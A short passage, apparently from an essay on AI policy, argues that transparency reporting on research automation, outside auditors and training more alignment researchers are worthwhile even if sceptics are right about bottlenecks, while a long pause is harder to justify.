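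Some preparations would do little harm if the sceptics are right. Chan and colleagues propose that companies report to governments and outside auditors how far they have automated their research and what is holding it back. If bottlenecks are as severe as sceptics believe, these reports would be good evidence for their view. Nearly all the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed favoured some kind of transparency measure, but they were divided over "red lines" that would trigger a strong response from developers or governments. Training more alignment researchers is also worth starting early, because a company can't hire people with years of experience at short notice.

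A long pause is harder to defend on these grounds. If automated research is decades away, a pause would delay medical and economic benefits to make time for alignment work that researchers could have done without it. A sceptic can therefore support reporting, outside evaluators and more alignment research now, while opposing a pause until there is better evidence that the danger is close.
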